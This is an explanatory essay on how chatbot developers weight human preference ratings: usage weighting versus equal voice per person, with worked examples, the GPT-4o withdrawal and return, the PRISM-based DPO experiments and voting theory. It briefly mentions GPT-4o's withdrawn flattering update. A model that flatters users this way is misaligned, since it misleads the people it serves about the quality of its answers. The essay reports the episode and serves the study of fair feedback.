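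To give subscribers' ratings extra weight, a company would need to know which ratings came from subscribers. Google collects information about paid subscriptions and says it uses the data it collects for purposes that include improving its services. Anthropic removes the user's ID from a rating before using it, according to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. This would make it harder both to favour subscribers and to give each person an equal voice, unless the company kept a label for the plan or the person. Neither company's policy rules out such a label, but none of the three companies appears to have published a training weight that depends on what a user pays.

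### How money could still buy influence

The simplest way for money to matter is through use. Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's consumer users subscribe, that each subscriber receives five times as many answers as a free user, and that everyone rates the same fraction of answers. Subscribers then supply

$$\frac{0.05\times5}{0.05\times5+0.95}\approx21\%$$

of the ratings. That is four times their share of the users, but well short of a majority. To supply half of the ratings, they would have to receive 19 times as many answers as free users. The companies document that plans differ in their limits, but they don't publish ratings by plan, so the actual share is a guess. In any case the advantage comes from use and not from payment as such: a free user who rated just as often would have the same weight, and equal voice would bring the subscribers back to 5 percent.

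Paying may also bring influence through early access. People who try a feature before its general release can influence it while the developer is still willing to change it, and their data may enter training too. Anthropic treats joining its Trusted Tester Program as opting in to training. Google offers the beta version of Gemini Spark, which carries out tasks for the user in a remote browser, only while Keep Activity is on. These rules link testing to training but do not require testers to pay. However, companies often give new features to subscribers first, and in those cases paying would bring earlier influence. It is unknown whether early testers' ratings change a model more than later ratings do.

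Money would have a much more direct effect if a company chose between two versions of a model by comparing revenue. An A/B test on revenue weights each person by what they pay. Someone who pays $200 a month counts as much as ten people who pay $20, and a free user counts only through advertising or the chance of subscribing later. If a model has 95 free users and 5 subscribers who each pay $20, a new version that pleases all the free users but makes one subscriber cancel would cut revenue by a fifth and fail the test. A test on subscriber retention would also leave out the 95 free users.

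Companies that earn part of their revenue from subscriptions probably consider cancellations when they release a model, but this is an inference from their business. None of the three appears to have named revenue or subscriber retention as a launch criterion. The two engagement measures that Nie and colleagues used at Meta count activity, not payment.

Large customers can also ask directly for what they want. The documented concessions mostly concern which models stay available. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets these organisations keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work to newer ones. When OpenAI retired several models on 13 February 2026, Enterprise workspaces kept GPT-5 for six more days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

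Business customers also have a more direct way to influence training. API customers can share their evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and OpenAI uses them to inform its future testing and training. It runs up to seven shared evaluations a week free of charge. If OpenAI tested every new model on a company's tasks, that company could have far more influence than someone pressing thumbs-down, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether this has happened. Google doesn't train on ratings from Workspace customers, but it uses them to help decide which improvements to prioritise. Large customers probably also ask developers privately to change how a model behaves, but there is no public record of what they asked for or whether a developer retrained a model in response.

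### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

The best-known case of paying users changing a company's decision involves GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says the model came back for paying subscribers.

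OpenAI (2026) later attributed GPT-4o's return to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users". Some needed more time to move their work to a new model, particularly generating creative ideas, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Its reasons were that its newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a second revolt in *Fortune*, partly over the newer model's colder personality. This time OpenAI went ahead, although developers could still pay to use GPT-4o through the API.

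The 0.1 percent is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say which total it had used. If the total was ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025, 0.1 percent would be 700,000 people. But if the total included free users, most of the people in it could not have chosen GPT-4o at all. Supposing again that one user in 20 subscribes, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of subscribers, which is still a small minority but less negligible. The figure is also a share of people, not messages, so GPT-4o's share of messages could have been higher if its remaining users sent more messages than average.

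Subscribers clearly influenced which product OpenAI offered, since they quickly got back a model that free users did not. It is less clear how much their money mattered, because they also complained loudly in public. Without those complaints they might have achieved nothing in August, and free users might have achieved something by complaining as loudly. OpenAI also withdrew the model six months later, even though its users were paying customers.

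None of this required changing users' weights in training. GPT-4o already existed, so OpenAI only had to make it available again. In the earlier example of 100 users, the developer could likewise keep an old chatbot available for the ten people who love style X, without changing any $w_i$ or the reward gap between X and Z in the new chatbot.

OpenAI's statement that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is better evidence of influence on the models themselves. The company cites improvements in personality and support for creative work, and more ways to customise replies, including a Friendly style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But it does not explain how the feedback led to these changes. Staff could have read the complaints and set new goals for the next model, or given annotators different instructions. Style controls may not need new training. Because Plus and Pro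 conversations are available for training by default, subscribers' ratings could also have affected the newer models with the same weight as anyone else's. Showing that OpenAI gives paying users more weight would require its training weights for each plan, or an experiment in which the same rating changed the reward model more when it came from a subscriber.

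## How to count each person once, and what happens when it is done

The simplest way to give everyone equal weight is per-person normalisation. The developer keeps every rating and only has to store one extra number with each, a weight of $1/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of ratings person $i$ gave.

Training complicates this slightly because it adjusts the model after each small batch of ratings. Sana and colleagues divide the weighted loss in each batch by the batch's total weight, so that a batch full of heavy users' ratings doesn't produce an unusually small adjustment. This steadies training but gives heavy users back a little influence. If each batch held only one rating, that rating's weight would cancel out and the result would be usage weighting. With about 33 ratings per batch, roughly what their training run works out to, the error is small. In the invented example of 100 users,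 X's share against Z would be between 41 and 42 percent instead of 40.

Sampling a person first, and then one of their ratings, avoids the problem because the sampled ratings need no weights. It also shows how often training reuses light users' ratings. In 1,000 draws from the example, each of the disadvantaged users' 60 ratings would come up about five times, while only about 93 of the heavy users' 640 ratings would come up at all. The model may then learn light users' ratings of particular answers better than it learns their general tastes.

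A third method is to cap the number of ratings per person. A cap is easy to explain and apply, but it only removes ratings from people above it, so people below it still count for less. With a cap of five in the example, the heavy users' share falls from 64 to 12 percent. Most of that goes to the ordinary users, who end up with 73 percent, while the disadvantaged users get 15 percent, half their share of the population. The cap has to be lowered to two before everybody counts equally, and that discards 800 of the 1,000 ratings.

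None of these methods changes the model that training starts from. Stanford's textbook chapter points out that if a developer trained the starting model in direct preference optimisation (DPO) on past data, that model already reflects whoever supplied most of those data. Suppose the starting chatbot learned from usage-weighted ratings and writes in X rather than Z 79 percent of the time. If the developer switches to equal voice with $\beta=1$, the DPO equation gives log-odds of $1.32-0.41=0.92$, up to rounding, so X still appears in 71 percent of answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the new ratings count for much more, and X falls to 6 percent.

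### The price in precision

Unequal weights make an average noisier, because a few heavily weighted ratings can swing it. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as informative as the weighted set. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) uses it in this form:

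$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of ratings, $n$. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, gives the equivalent formula $n/(1+CV^2)$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

Under equal voice, the weights in the example add up to 100. Their squares add up to 0.16 for the heavy users, 12 for the ordinary users and 15 for the disadvantaged users, a total of 27.16. The effective number of ratings is therefore $10{,}000/27.16$, or about 368. The same formula gives the effective number of people when each person's total weight is used in place of the weight of each rating.

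| Rule | X | Y | Z | Effective ratings | Effective people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage weighting | 64% | 30% | 6% | 1,000 | 23.5 |
| Cap of 20 ratings | 36% | 54% | 11% | 560 | 56 |
| Cap of 5 ratings | 12% | 73% | 15% | 410 | 90 |
| Cap of 2 ratings | 10% | 60% | 30% | 200 | 100 |
| Equal voice by normalisation | 10% | 60% | 30% | 368 | 100 |
| Compensatory weighting, c = 3 | 6% | 38% | 56% | 174 | 75 |

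Capping each person at two ratings and normalisation give the groups identical shares, but normalisation keeps almost twice as much information because it averages all of a person's ratings instead of discarding all but two. Most of the difference comes from the 60 ordinary users, who would each lose three of their five ratings under the cap. Compensatory weighting loses the most information because it puts most of the weight on the 60 ratings from the people who rated least.

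If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of a percentage is 1.6 points with 1,000 effective ratings, 2.6 with 368 and 3.8 with 174. Switching from usage weighting to equal voice adds about one point to the standard error, but it moves X's share against Z by 39 points. Usage weighting would estimate the average preference of these 100 people more accurately only if the two methods' shares differed by less than about 2 points. With a million ratings spread among users in the same way, the difference would have to be less than a tenth of a point. A large chatbot therefore has more than enough ratings for equal voice in its overall averages, but it may still have too few in a rarely used language or on an unusual topic.

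*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* used the simpler average for its main results. Weighting annotators equally changed each category by less than a point. The simpler average is a sensible choice when the difference is that small, but a developer has to calculate both averages to know the difference.

Kish's formula assumes that the ratings are independent and equally noisy. *balance* (2023), another description of survey software, adds that it also assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. In the example, the two are strongly correlated because heavy users all want X. The effective sample size therefore measures how noisy an average is but cannot show whether the average represents the right people.

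Independence is also doubtful, because two ratings from one person usually have more in common than two ratings from strangers. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. If the 100 users are a random sample of a larger population, the precision of the average then depends on both of the last two columns:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}=\frac{\rho}{n_{\text{people}}}+\frac{1-\rho}{n_{\text{ratings}}}.$$

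With $\rho=0$, this gives the effective ratings in the table. With $\rho=0.1$, the effective sample is 194 for usage weighting, 290 for equal voice and 154 for compensatory weighting. Equal voice becomes more precise than usage weighting once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.05, because 64 ratings from one heavy user provide a lot of information about that user but little about anyone else.

According to Stanford's chapter, equal weights bring higher variance, while weighting by volume brings bias towards the people who participate most. This trade-off holds when people's ratings are nearly independent, but when tastes differ persistently, weighting by volume can bring both the bias and the higher variance.

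When each person has an equal voice, some people's whole weight rests on one or two ratings. One remedy is partial pooling, which makes a separate estimate for each person but pulls it towards the average when there is little evidence about that person. *PEBS* (2026) applies this to reward models, adjusting the scale and offset of the reward for each rater. It argues that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings describes an average rater who may match no actual person. The method changes how well the model predicts each rater's ratings, but a developer who wants a single chatbot still has to choose how much weight to give each rater.

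### A panel drawn by lot

A developer can train only on the ratings of a small group of people instead of weighting everybody. Sana and colleagues do this in Democratic Preference Optimization, which uses their simulated citizens' assembly. An algorithm sets up a lottery among the panels that meet the demographic quotas. It makes the chance of selection as high as possible for the person least likely to be chosen, then for the next least likely, and so on. People with the same answers on every quota attribute have the same chance. The developer draws one panel and gives each member an equal voice.

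Sana and colleagues prove that weighting all raters by their chance of selection gives the panel objective averaged over all possible draws. In theory, the reweighted model and the panel model are therefore trained towards the same objective, though a single panel can differ from the average by luck.

Their data came from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built from 8,011 conversations between 1,500 paid participants and 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The participants were born in 75 countries, and the researchers asked each of them for six conversations. For each opening message, a participant saw up to four answers from different models and rated them on a slider. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile, so ratings can be counted by person. The sample includes groups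 matched to the UK and US censuses, but overall it skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Per-person normalisation has little to correct in PRISM. Everybody was asked for six conversations, so the number of ratings per person varies far less than it would with a deployed chatbot. Ignoring ties, someone who ended every conversation after two turns would still supply nearly half as many comparisons as someone who continued each for ten. In the example of 100 users, the corresponding ratio is 32 to 1.

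Sana and colleagues turned the ratings into 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 raters and used DPO to train Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one version on all pairs without weights, one on all pairs with weights, one on pairs from a 145-person panel, and one on a subset that PRISM marks as representative of the US. A fifth version had no preference training.

To compare the five models, the researchers used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and the models answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question five times by how well they followed the principle, with the answers in random order. Each score below is the average number of other models that the model beat per ranking, so the maximum is 4.

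| 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Preference pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4). The panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8 percent of the time (60.2 to 63.4). The five ranked in the same order for the two smaller models.

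The 52.0 percent is a small gain, and it cannot be attributed to equal voice because the reweighted model used both per-person normalisation and demographic weights, while the unweighted model used neither. Separating their effects would require another model with normalisation but equal weights for all raters. The judge also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7 percent of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably conclude that this mild preference does not explain the overall ranking, but it is large enough to matter for a gap of two points.

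The panel's larger gain is harder to interpret. If a more representative set of raters were the only cause, the reweighted model should have gained about as much, since its objective is the average over possible panels. All models were trained for 3,538 steps, so the panel model went through its smaller set of pairs about 20 times and the full-data models through theirs twice. The panel model also changed more during training. It still came first when the researchers stopped it after 2,200 steps, so that it had changed about as much as the others, but by then it had been trained on each pair about 12 times.

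PRISM's US sample, which also had few raters and many repetitions, came second. The advantage could therefore come from training repeatedly on fewer people, whoever they are. Training a model on 145 raters chosen at random without quotas would test this, but none of the five models was trained that way. The confidence intervals don't settle the question either, because they reflect variation among the judge's rankings but not the chance variation from drawing one panel and training one model on it.

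Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK, although its quotas matched US adults on each attribute separately. The researchers searched the whole PRISM pool because the quotas would otherwise have been hard to fill. A British panellist may share an American's age, religion and education but not their political views. The evaluation also used a language model to judge agreement with principles that Americans had chosen, and did not ask the raters or any users whether they liked the results.

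### Less weight for active users in a deployed assistant

A smartphone assistant provides evidence from actual use, though for a much weaker adjustment. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model behind OPPO's Xiaobu Assistant, which has more than 150 million monthly users. When someone opens the assistant, the model writes five suggested requests, based partly on the person's past clicks, and the assistant displays at most three. Training treats the set as good if the user clicks any displayed suggestion and as bad otherwise.

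Highly active users supply a large part of these records, so the researchers divided users into groups by activity and weighted each record by

$$w=\sigma(\text{CTR}_{\text{avg}}-\text{CTR}_{\text{group}})+0.5.$$

CTR is the click-through rate, the percentage of displayed suggestions that users click, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A group with an average click-through rate gets a weight of 1. The weight falls as the rate rises, so more active groups generally get lower weights. All weights stay between 0.5 and 1.5.

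This softens usage weighting but is still far from equal voice. The formula applies to each record, so someone with a hundred records still has far more influence than someone with two. No record can count more than three times as much as another, but equal voice in the 100-person example requires a ratio of 32. X would still come first in that example, with 45 percent, even if the heavy users had the lowest possible weight, the disadvantaged users the highest and the ordinary users a weight of 1. In practice the weights vary less. When the overall rate is 1.06 percent, a group with a rate of 2.01 percent gets a weight of 0.78 and a group with a rate of 0.78 percent gets a weight of 1.07.

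Shi and colleagues tested the change on randomly assigned users. Among people who had clicked less than average in the past, clicks per suggestion shown rose from 0.78 to 0.85 percent. They report this as a 9.0 percent gain, which seems to be calculated from the rounded rates, since their raw counts give 8.0 percent. Among more responsive users the gain was 1.0 percent, which could be due to chance. The change therefore helped the less responsive users without detectable loss for the others.

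One likely reason is that the model's input includes each user's history, so it can suggest different things to different people. A group can then gain influence over its own suggestions without changing everyone else's. The conflict would be harder to resolve for a chatbot that must use one tone or policy for all users. The test also measures only clicks, which show that a suggestion was tempting but not that the answer was useful or reflected the person's values. Because the click-through rate pools all displayed suggestions, people who open the assistant more often count for more in the test itself.

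### Why a majority can still take everything

Equal voice determines how many votes each style gets, but training still has to turn those votes into answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of almost equal size that want different responses. If nothing holds the chatbot close to its starting model, the usual method gives the slightly larger group's response every time, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the chatbot's behaviour. In the 100-person example under equal voice, every answer would be in style Y, which the 60 ordinary users prefer, and the other 40 would never get their favourite.

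Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, which requires a model to give each response with a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The purest way to do this is to pick a person at random for each answer and use that person's favourite. But you can't tell from pooled comparisons how many people rank each response first, because different populations can produce the same comparison results.

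The comparisons do give an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is Y will choose Y over any alternative, so the share of people who rank Y first cannot exceed Y's worst result against a single opponent. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit, $u_i$, for each response and then set

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

Suppose again that heavy and disadvantaged users all rank Y second, while ordinary users split evenly between X and Z as their second choice. X's worst result is 10 percent, against Y; Y's is 70 percent, against Z; and Z's is 30 percent, against Y. If each result is divided by their total, 110 percent, the chatbot would use X in 9 percent of answers, Y in 64 percent and Z in 27 percent. These are close to the true shares of 10, 60 and 30 percent, and the developer did not need to know who belonged to which group.

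The rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share $w$ of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite above $(w+1)/2$, however it answers. This general limit is loose, since it would allow a group with 30 percent of the population to reach 65 percent. Kim and colleagues also give a tighter limit, $u/(u+1-w)$, which is 30 percent for the disadvantaged users in the example.

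Ordinary training has no such protection. With compensatory weights of $c=3$, the compromise style Y had the highest Borda score, 0.69 against 0.66 for Z. If the disadvantaged users falsely claimed to prefer X to Y, Y's score would fall to 0.41 and the model would give every answer in style Z. Under the proportional rule, the same lie would reduce Z's share of answers from 53 to 47 percent.

However, proportionality gives users their favourite style less often on average. If the chatbot always used Y, 60 percent of users would get their favourite in any given answer. Under the proportional rule, the average user gets their favourite 47 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee proportionality and also always select a response that beats every other in majority votes. They add a setting that moves gradually from one goal to the other.

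Their experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films shows the trade-off. The fully proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time and gave every film at least 49 percent of the probability implied by its share of first choices. Standard training beat a random film 78 percent of the time but gave some people's favourites no probability at all. The gain in proportionality was smaller in language models with simulated raters. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional version guaranteed each colour's supporters only 9 percent of their proportional share, compared with zero for DPO. The method would need to improve considerably before it could give a chatbot's users anything close to proportional influence.

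It also assumes that the comparisons are a fair sample of the population. If heavy users supply most of the comparisons, the chatbot's answers will reflect people in proportion to how much they use it. A developer who wants the answers to reflect each person equally has to normalise the ratings first.

### Telling people apart

All of these methods require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference data do not reliably include rater IDs. Even when they do, an ID usually identifies an account rather than a person. A family may share one account, and one person may have separate accounts for home and work.

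Equal voice also gives people a reason to open more accounts, because each account counts as another person. Under usage weighting, someone who spreads 64 ratings over many accounts gains nothing, because the total is still 64. If each of the ten heavy users in the example divided their ratings among 32 accounts, the developer would count 410 people under equal voice, and those ten would hold 78 percent of the weight, compared with 64 percent under usage weighting. Kim and colleagues' limit on manipulation would not prevent this, since it depends on a group's share of the population and the extra accounts inflate that share.

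A developer can make duplicate accounts harder to create by requiring a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity. Each requirement shuts out some people, and the developer has to collect more personal information about the rest. The developer could instead give new or barely used accounts less weight until they have some history, but real people who rarely use the system would lose influence too.

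## Should each person count equally, or in proportion to use?

A chatbot shared by many people can't satisfy all their preferences. When those preferences conflict, usage weighting favours the people who rate the most answers. The best reason to accept this is that a chatbot does good through its individual answers, and heavy users receive a large share of them.

### The argument from total benefit

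Keep $u_i$ for the number of answers person $i$ receives in a month. Write $g_i$ for what that person gains per answer, on average, if the chatbot uses style A instead of style B. Someone who prefers B has a negative $g_i$. The total gain from choosing A is

$$G=\sum_i u_i\,g_i.$$

A developer who wants to do as much good as possible should choose A whenever $G$ is positive. Someone who receives a thousand answers a month affects this sum far more than someone who receives ten, but not because the developer considers the heavier user more important.

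Suppose that, in the example of 100 users, everyone rates the same fraction of answers. The ten heavy users then receive 64 percent of all answers. Counting each person equally would lead to style Y, which the 60 ordinary users want, and 70 percent of answers would be in a style that their reader did not choose. Style X, which the heavy users want, would reduce that to 36 percent. Anyone who defends equal voice has to explain why it is acceptable to give more unsuitable answers.

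The argument from total benefit supports weighting people by the number of answers they receive, $u_i$. Usage weighting, as usually done by pooling the ratings, instead weights them by the number of ratings they give, $N_i=u_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the fraction of answers that person $i$ rates. The two agree only if everyone rates the same fraction. A developer whose logs record how many answers each account receives could correct for this by normalising each person's ratings and then setting $w_i=u_i$. Someone who rarely rates answers would then count as much as an equally active person who rates them constantly.

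A harder problem is that $g_i$ differs between people, and a choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the chosen one was. If ordinary users are indifferent between X and Z, X brings more total benefit than Z unless disadvantaged users gain more than 10.7 times as much per answer as heavy users do. That ratio is large but not absurd, since someone who asks two questions a month about an eviction notice may have far more at stake in each answer than someone who asks for small edits to a program all day. If disadvantaged users are indifferent between X and Y, Y is better if ordinary users gain only a little more than 2.1 times as much per answer as heavy users do.

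### When influence follows stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, defend the more general principle that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is the decision's effect on their interests, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey understand in terms of human flourishing. Strong feelings alone do not create a stake, and its size cannot be measured in money alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in national elections, where they think citizens' stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, they argue that giving everyone an equal vote shows too little respect for the people most affected, because people with little at stake can overrule them.

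Suppose a change would make 60 people lose 1 unit of well-being each and 40 people gain 2 units each. A simple majority would reject it, despite a net gain of 20 units. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the change passes by 80 to 60. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, for any pair of options, the weighted majority picks the one with the larger total well-being if people vote for their own interests and each vote's weight equals the size of the voter's gain or loss. Their theorem also covers totals that give priority to the worse off.

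Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when the stakes are known, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. Similarly, a chatbot company can tell from its logs how much people use the product but not which style they like.

Voluntary ratings could give people with more at stake more influence without any explicit weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a 40 percent minority with high stakes, who would lose an equal vote if everyone took part but can win if enough of the indifferent majority stays at home. Chatbot users may similarly rate answers more often when the answers matter to them. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey warn that abstention can also leave important interests underrepresented, and a chatbot user may abstain for lack of time rather than indifference.

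Use is a poor measure of stakes partly because it gives each person a single number, while stakes vary from one decision to the next. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, describe three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and hardly at all to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, and each person loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass.

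Usage weighting varies somewhat by topic, because people rate answers to their own questions. A heavy user who only writes programs gives no ratings on medical advice. But if a developer trains one reward model on ratings from all topics, programmers' preference for terse answers may also affect how the chatbot talks to someone who is grieving.

Angell and Huseby also consider the objection that rich people, who have property and investments in many places, would gain more votes. They reply that a larger sum of money does not always mean a stronger interest. A small group of poor people who might lose a site important to their way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire with one investment among many. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence overall. Their reply depends on comparing the effects of decisions on people's lives, and a count of messages or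 ratings doesn't measure those effects.

### Experience, contribution and payment

Heavy users know the product well, have seen it fail in more ways, and may recognise a confidently stated mistake that a newcomer would miss. John Stuart Mill used a similar argument for plural voting, which would have given educated people several votes because they supposedly understood public questions better and judged them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this argument. They say technical knowledge helps people judge whether a policy will achieve its aim, but doesn't make them better at understanding other people's interests or more willing to advance them. They think experts should gain influence by persuading others with reasons, not by having more votes.

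They allow an exception for decisions in which people want the same thing and differ only in what they know. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that developers might give more weight to experienced or highly rated evaluators. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. A standard result is that if voters share a goal and make independent mistakes, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $q$ is proportional to $\log(q/(1-q))$. Someone right 80 percent of the time should therefore get about 3.4 times the weight of someone right 60 percent of the time.

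This result supports giving moderately more weight to each rating from a more accurate person. Usage weighting does not do this, since an expert's hundredth rating counts as much as a newcomer's first. It also gives experienced users more influence overall, whether or not experience has improved their judgement. A practised user may have learned to phrase questions so well that they no longer notice what confuses beginners.

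The argument from contribution is that people who supply most of the feedback have done most of the work and deserve more say in the result. Of the arguments for usage weighting, this one fits best, because the contribution is the ratings themselves. Farmers have debated the same question in agricultural cooperatives, businesses that they own jointly and use to sell crops or buy supplies. Reynolds, Gray and Kraenzle (1997) report in *Voting and Representation Systems in Agricultural Cooperatives* that supporters of proportional voting think it fair for the members who use a cooperative most to have the most control over it. Supporters of one member, one vote appeal to the equality of citizens in political elections.

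Reynolds and colleagues analysed answers from 1,340 cooperatives with farmers as direct members, and found that 93 percent gave each member one vote. This was partly because many states required it. In 18 states that allowed either equal or proportional voting, nearly 20 percent of cooperatives used proportional voting. Excluding Illinois, where past regulation had made it unusually common, the figure was 9 percent. Most cooperatives kept equal votes even though a small subset of members typically supplies most of the business, as Kenkel notes in *Patronage Thresholds for Voting Privileges*.

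The survey dates from 1995 and records only what farmers did, not whether it was fair. But it shows that people can accept equal votes among members who contribute very different amounts, even in an organisation they own. Cooperatives can reward larger contributions in other ways, such as by sharing surpluses in proportion to use. A chatbot company can also pay for feedback, as OpenAI does when it gives free tokens to customers who share their data. Contributors who have been paid have a weaker claim to extra influence.

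Paying for a subscription may show more reliably than words that someone values the product, but willingness to pay also depends on income. A $20 subscription takes 2 percent of a monthly income of $1,000 and 0.2 percent of an income of $10,000, so the poorer person probably has to value it much more to buy it. Someone who would benefit greatly but cannot afford to subscribe would have no weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that voting systems once excluded people without property, partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. They also note that shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. But a shareholder owns part of the company, whereas a subscriber has bought a service and received it.

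### Why use does not reveal preference

All these arguments treat use as evidence of something else, such as benefit, stake or knowledge. Stanford's textbook chapter calls the difficulty with this the inversion problem. Let $B$ be what a person does, $M$ what the person wants or knows, and $C$ the context, such as free time, fatigue or fluency in the language. Then

$$P(B\mid M,C)\neq P(B\mid M).$$

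Two people who want the same thing may behave differently because their circumstances differ. A developer who infers what people want from what they do therefore needs to know those circumstances.

Light use is much weaker evidence of indifference when a person is busy, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the people with plenty of free time value a chatbot highly, and so do half of those with little. Among people with plenty of free time, 80 percent of those who value it highly use it heavily, as do 40 percent of the rest. Among people with little free time, the figures are 20 and 5 percent. A light user with plenty of time then has a 25 percent chance of valuing the chatbot highly, while a light user with little time has a 46 percent chance.

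The textbook's example is an AI assistant for people who review scientific papers. One reviewer writes 800 words per review and another writes 400. The difference may reflect how much time they have rather than how thorough they are. The first could be a professor with a light teaching load, and the second a junior researcher who works 60 hours a week and writes reviews at midnight. If the assistant learns mostly from the professor, it will help the junior researcher less.

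These figures illustrate the problem but do not measure it. The same is true of the textbook's claim that a 10 percent bias in sampling can become a 40 percent gap in performance. In the chapter, this happens within a single round of feedback, but the accompanying slides, Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, describe a 10 percent advantage becoming 40 percent after 15 rounds. Neither source gives data from a deployed system.

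Chatbot use depends on similar circumstances. Some people must use a chatbot all day for work, and some can afford a plan with higher limits. People whose language the chatbot handles badly may give up after one attempt, even though a better version would help them a great deal. Failure can also increase use. Conversations in which Google's developers sounded negative ran longer than neutral ones. If this holds for chatbots generally, counting answers may credit a bad conversation with more benefit than a good one.

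Heavy use may also reflect dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day may be lonely or unable to stop, and may wish to use it less. The last few hours could add nothing to that person's well-being or even reduce it, but usage weighting would still count every rating from those hours. The more a product encourages this kind of use, the more weight its most dependent users would have in shaping it.

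Use still has some value as evidence, because many light users really do have little interest in how a chatbot behaves, and many heavy users benefit from every hour. The inversion problem also affects equal voice. Dividing by $N_i$ corrects for the number of ratings a person gives, but the developer still takes each rating at face value, even when a tired person clicked carelessly.

### The case for equal voice

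In voting theory, a rule is anonymous if swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. Conitzer and colleagues point out that anonymity rules out every form of weighted voting. Suppose that, in the choice between X and Z, a heavy user who prefers X swapped preferences with a disadvantaged user who prefers Z. X's share would fall from 79 to 73 percent under usage weighting but stay at 40 percent under equal voice.

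In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) showed that simple majority voting is the only rule for a group choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009) sets out these conditions in a lecture of the same title. The rule must always produce a result, though the result may be a tie. It must ignore who holds which view (anonymity), and it must treat the two options alike. If an option is tied or ahead and one person moves in its favour, that option must win. A majority vote in which one person's ballot counts twice meets every condition except anonymity.

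May's theorem gives only limited support to equal voice, because it applies to whatever the developer treats as a voter. If each rating is a voter, weighting by use meets the theorem's anonymity condition, since it ignores who gave the ratings. The argument for equal voice also has to assume that the developer owes equal treatment to people and not to ratings. In addition, the theorem covers only two options. As Hansen explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that with more options many different voting methods satisfy May's conditions, including counting first choices and adding up points for ranks.

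Research on social choice and AI mostly counts each person equally. Halpern and colleagues define the target of training by the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population prefers one response to another. A pooled dataset instead estimates the probability that a randomly drawn rating favours that response. Sana and colleagues also count people equally, by normalising by rater. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the democratic norms that apply to voting should apply to AI development at all.

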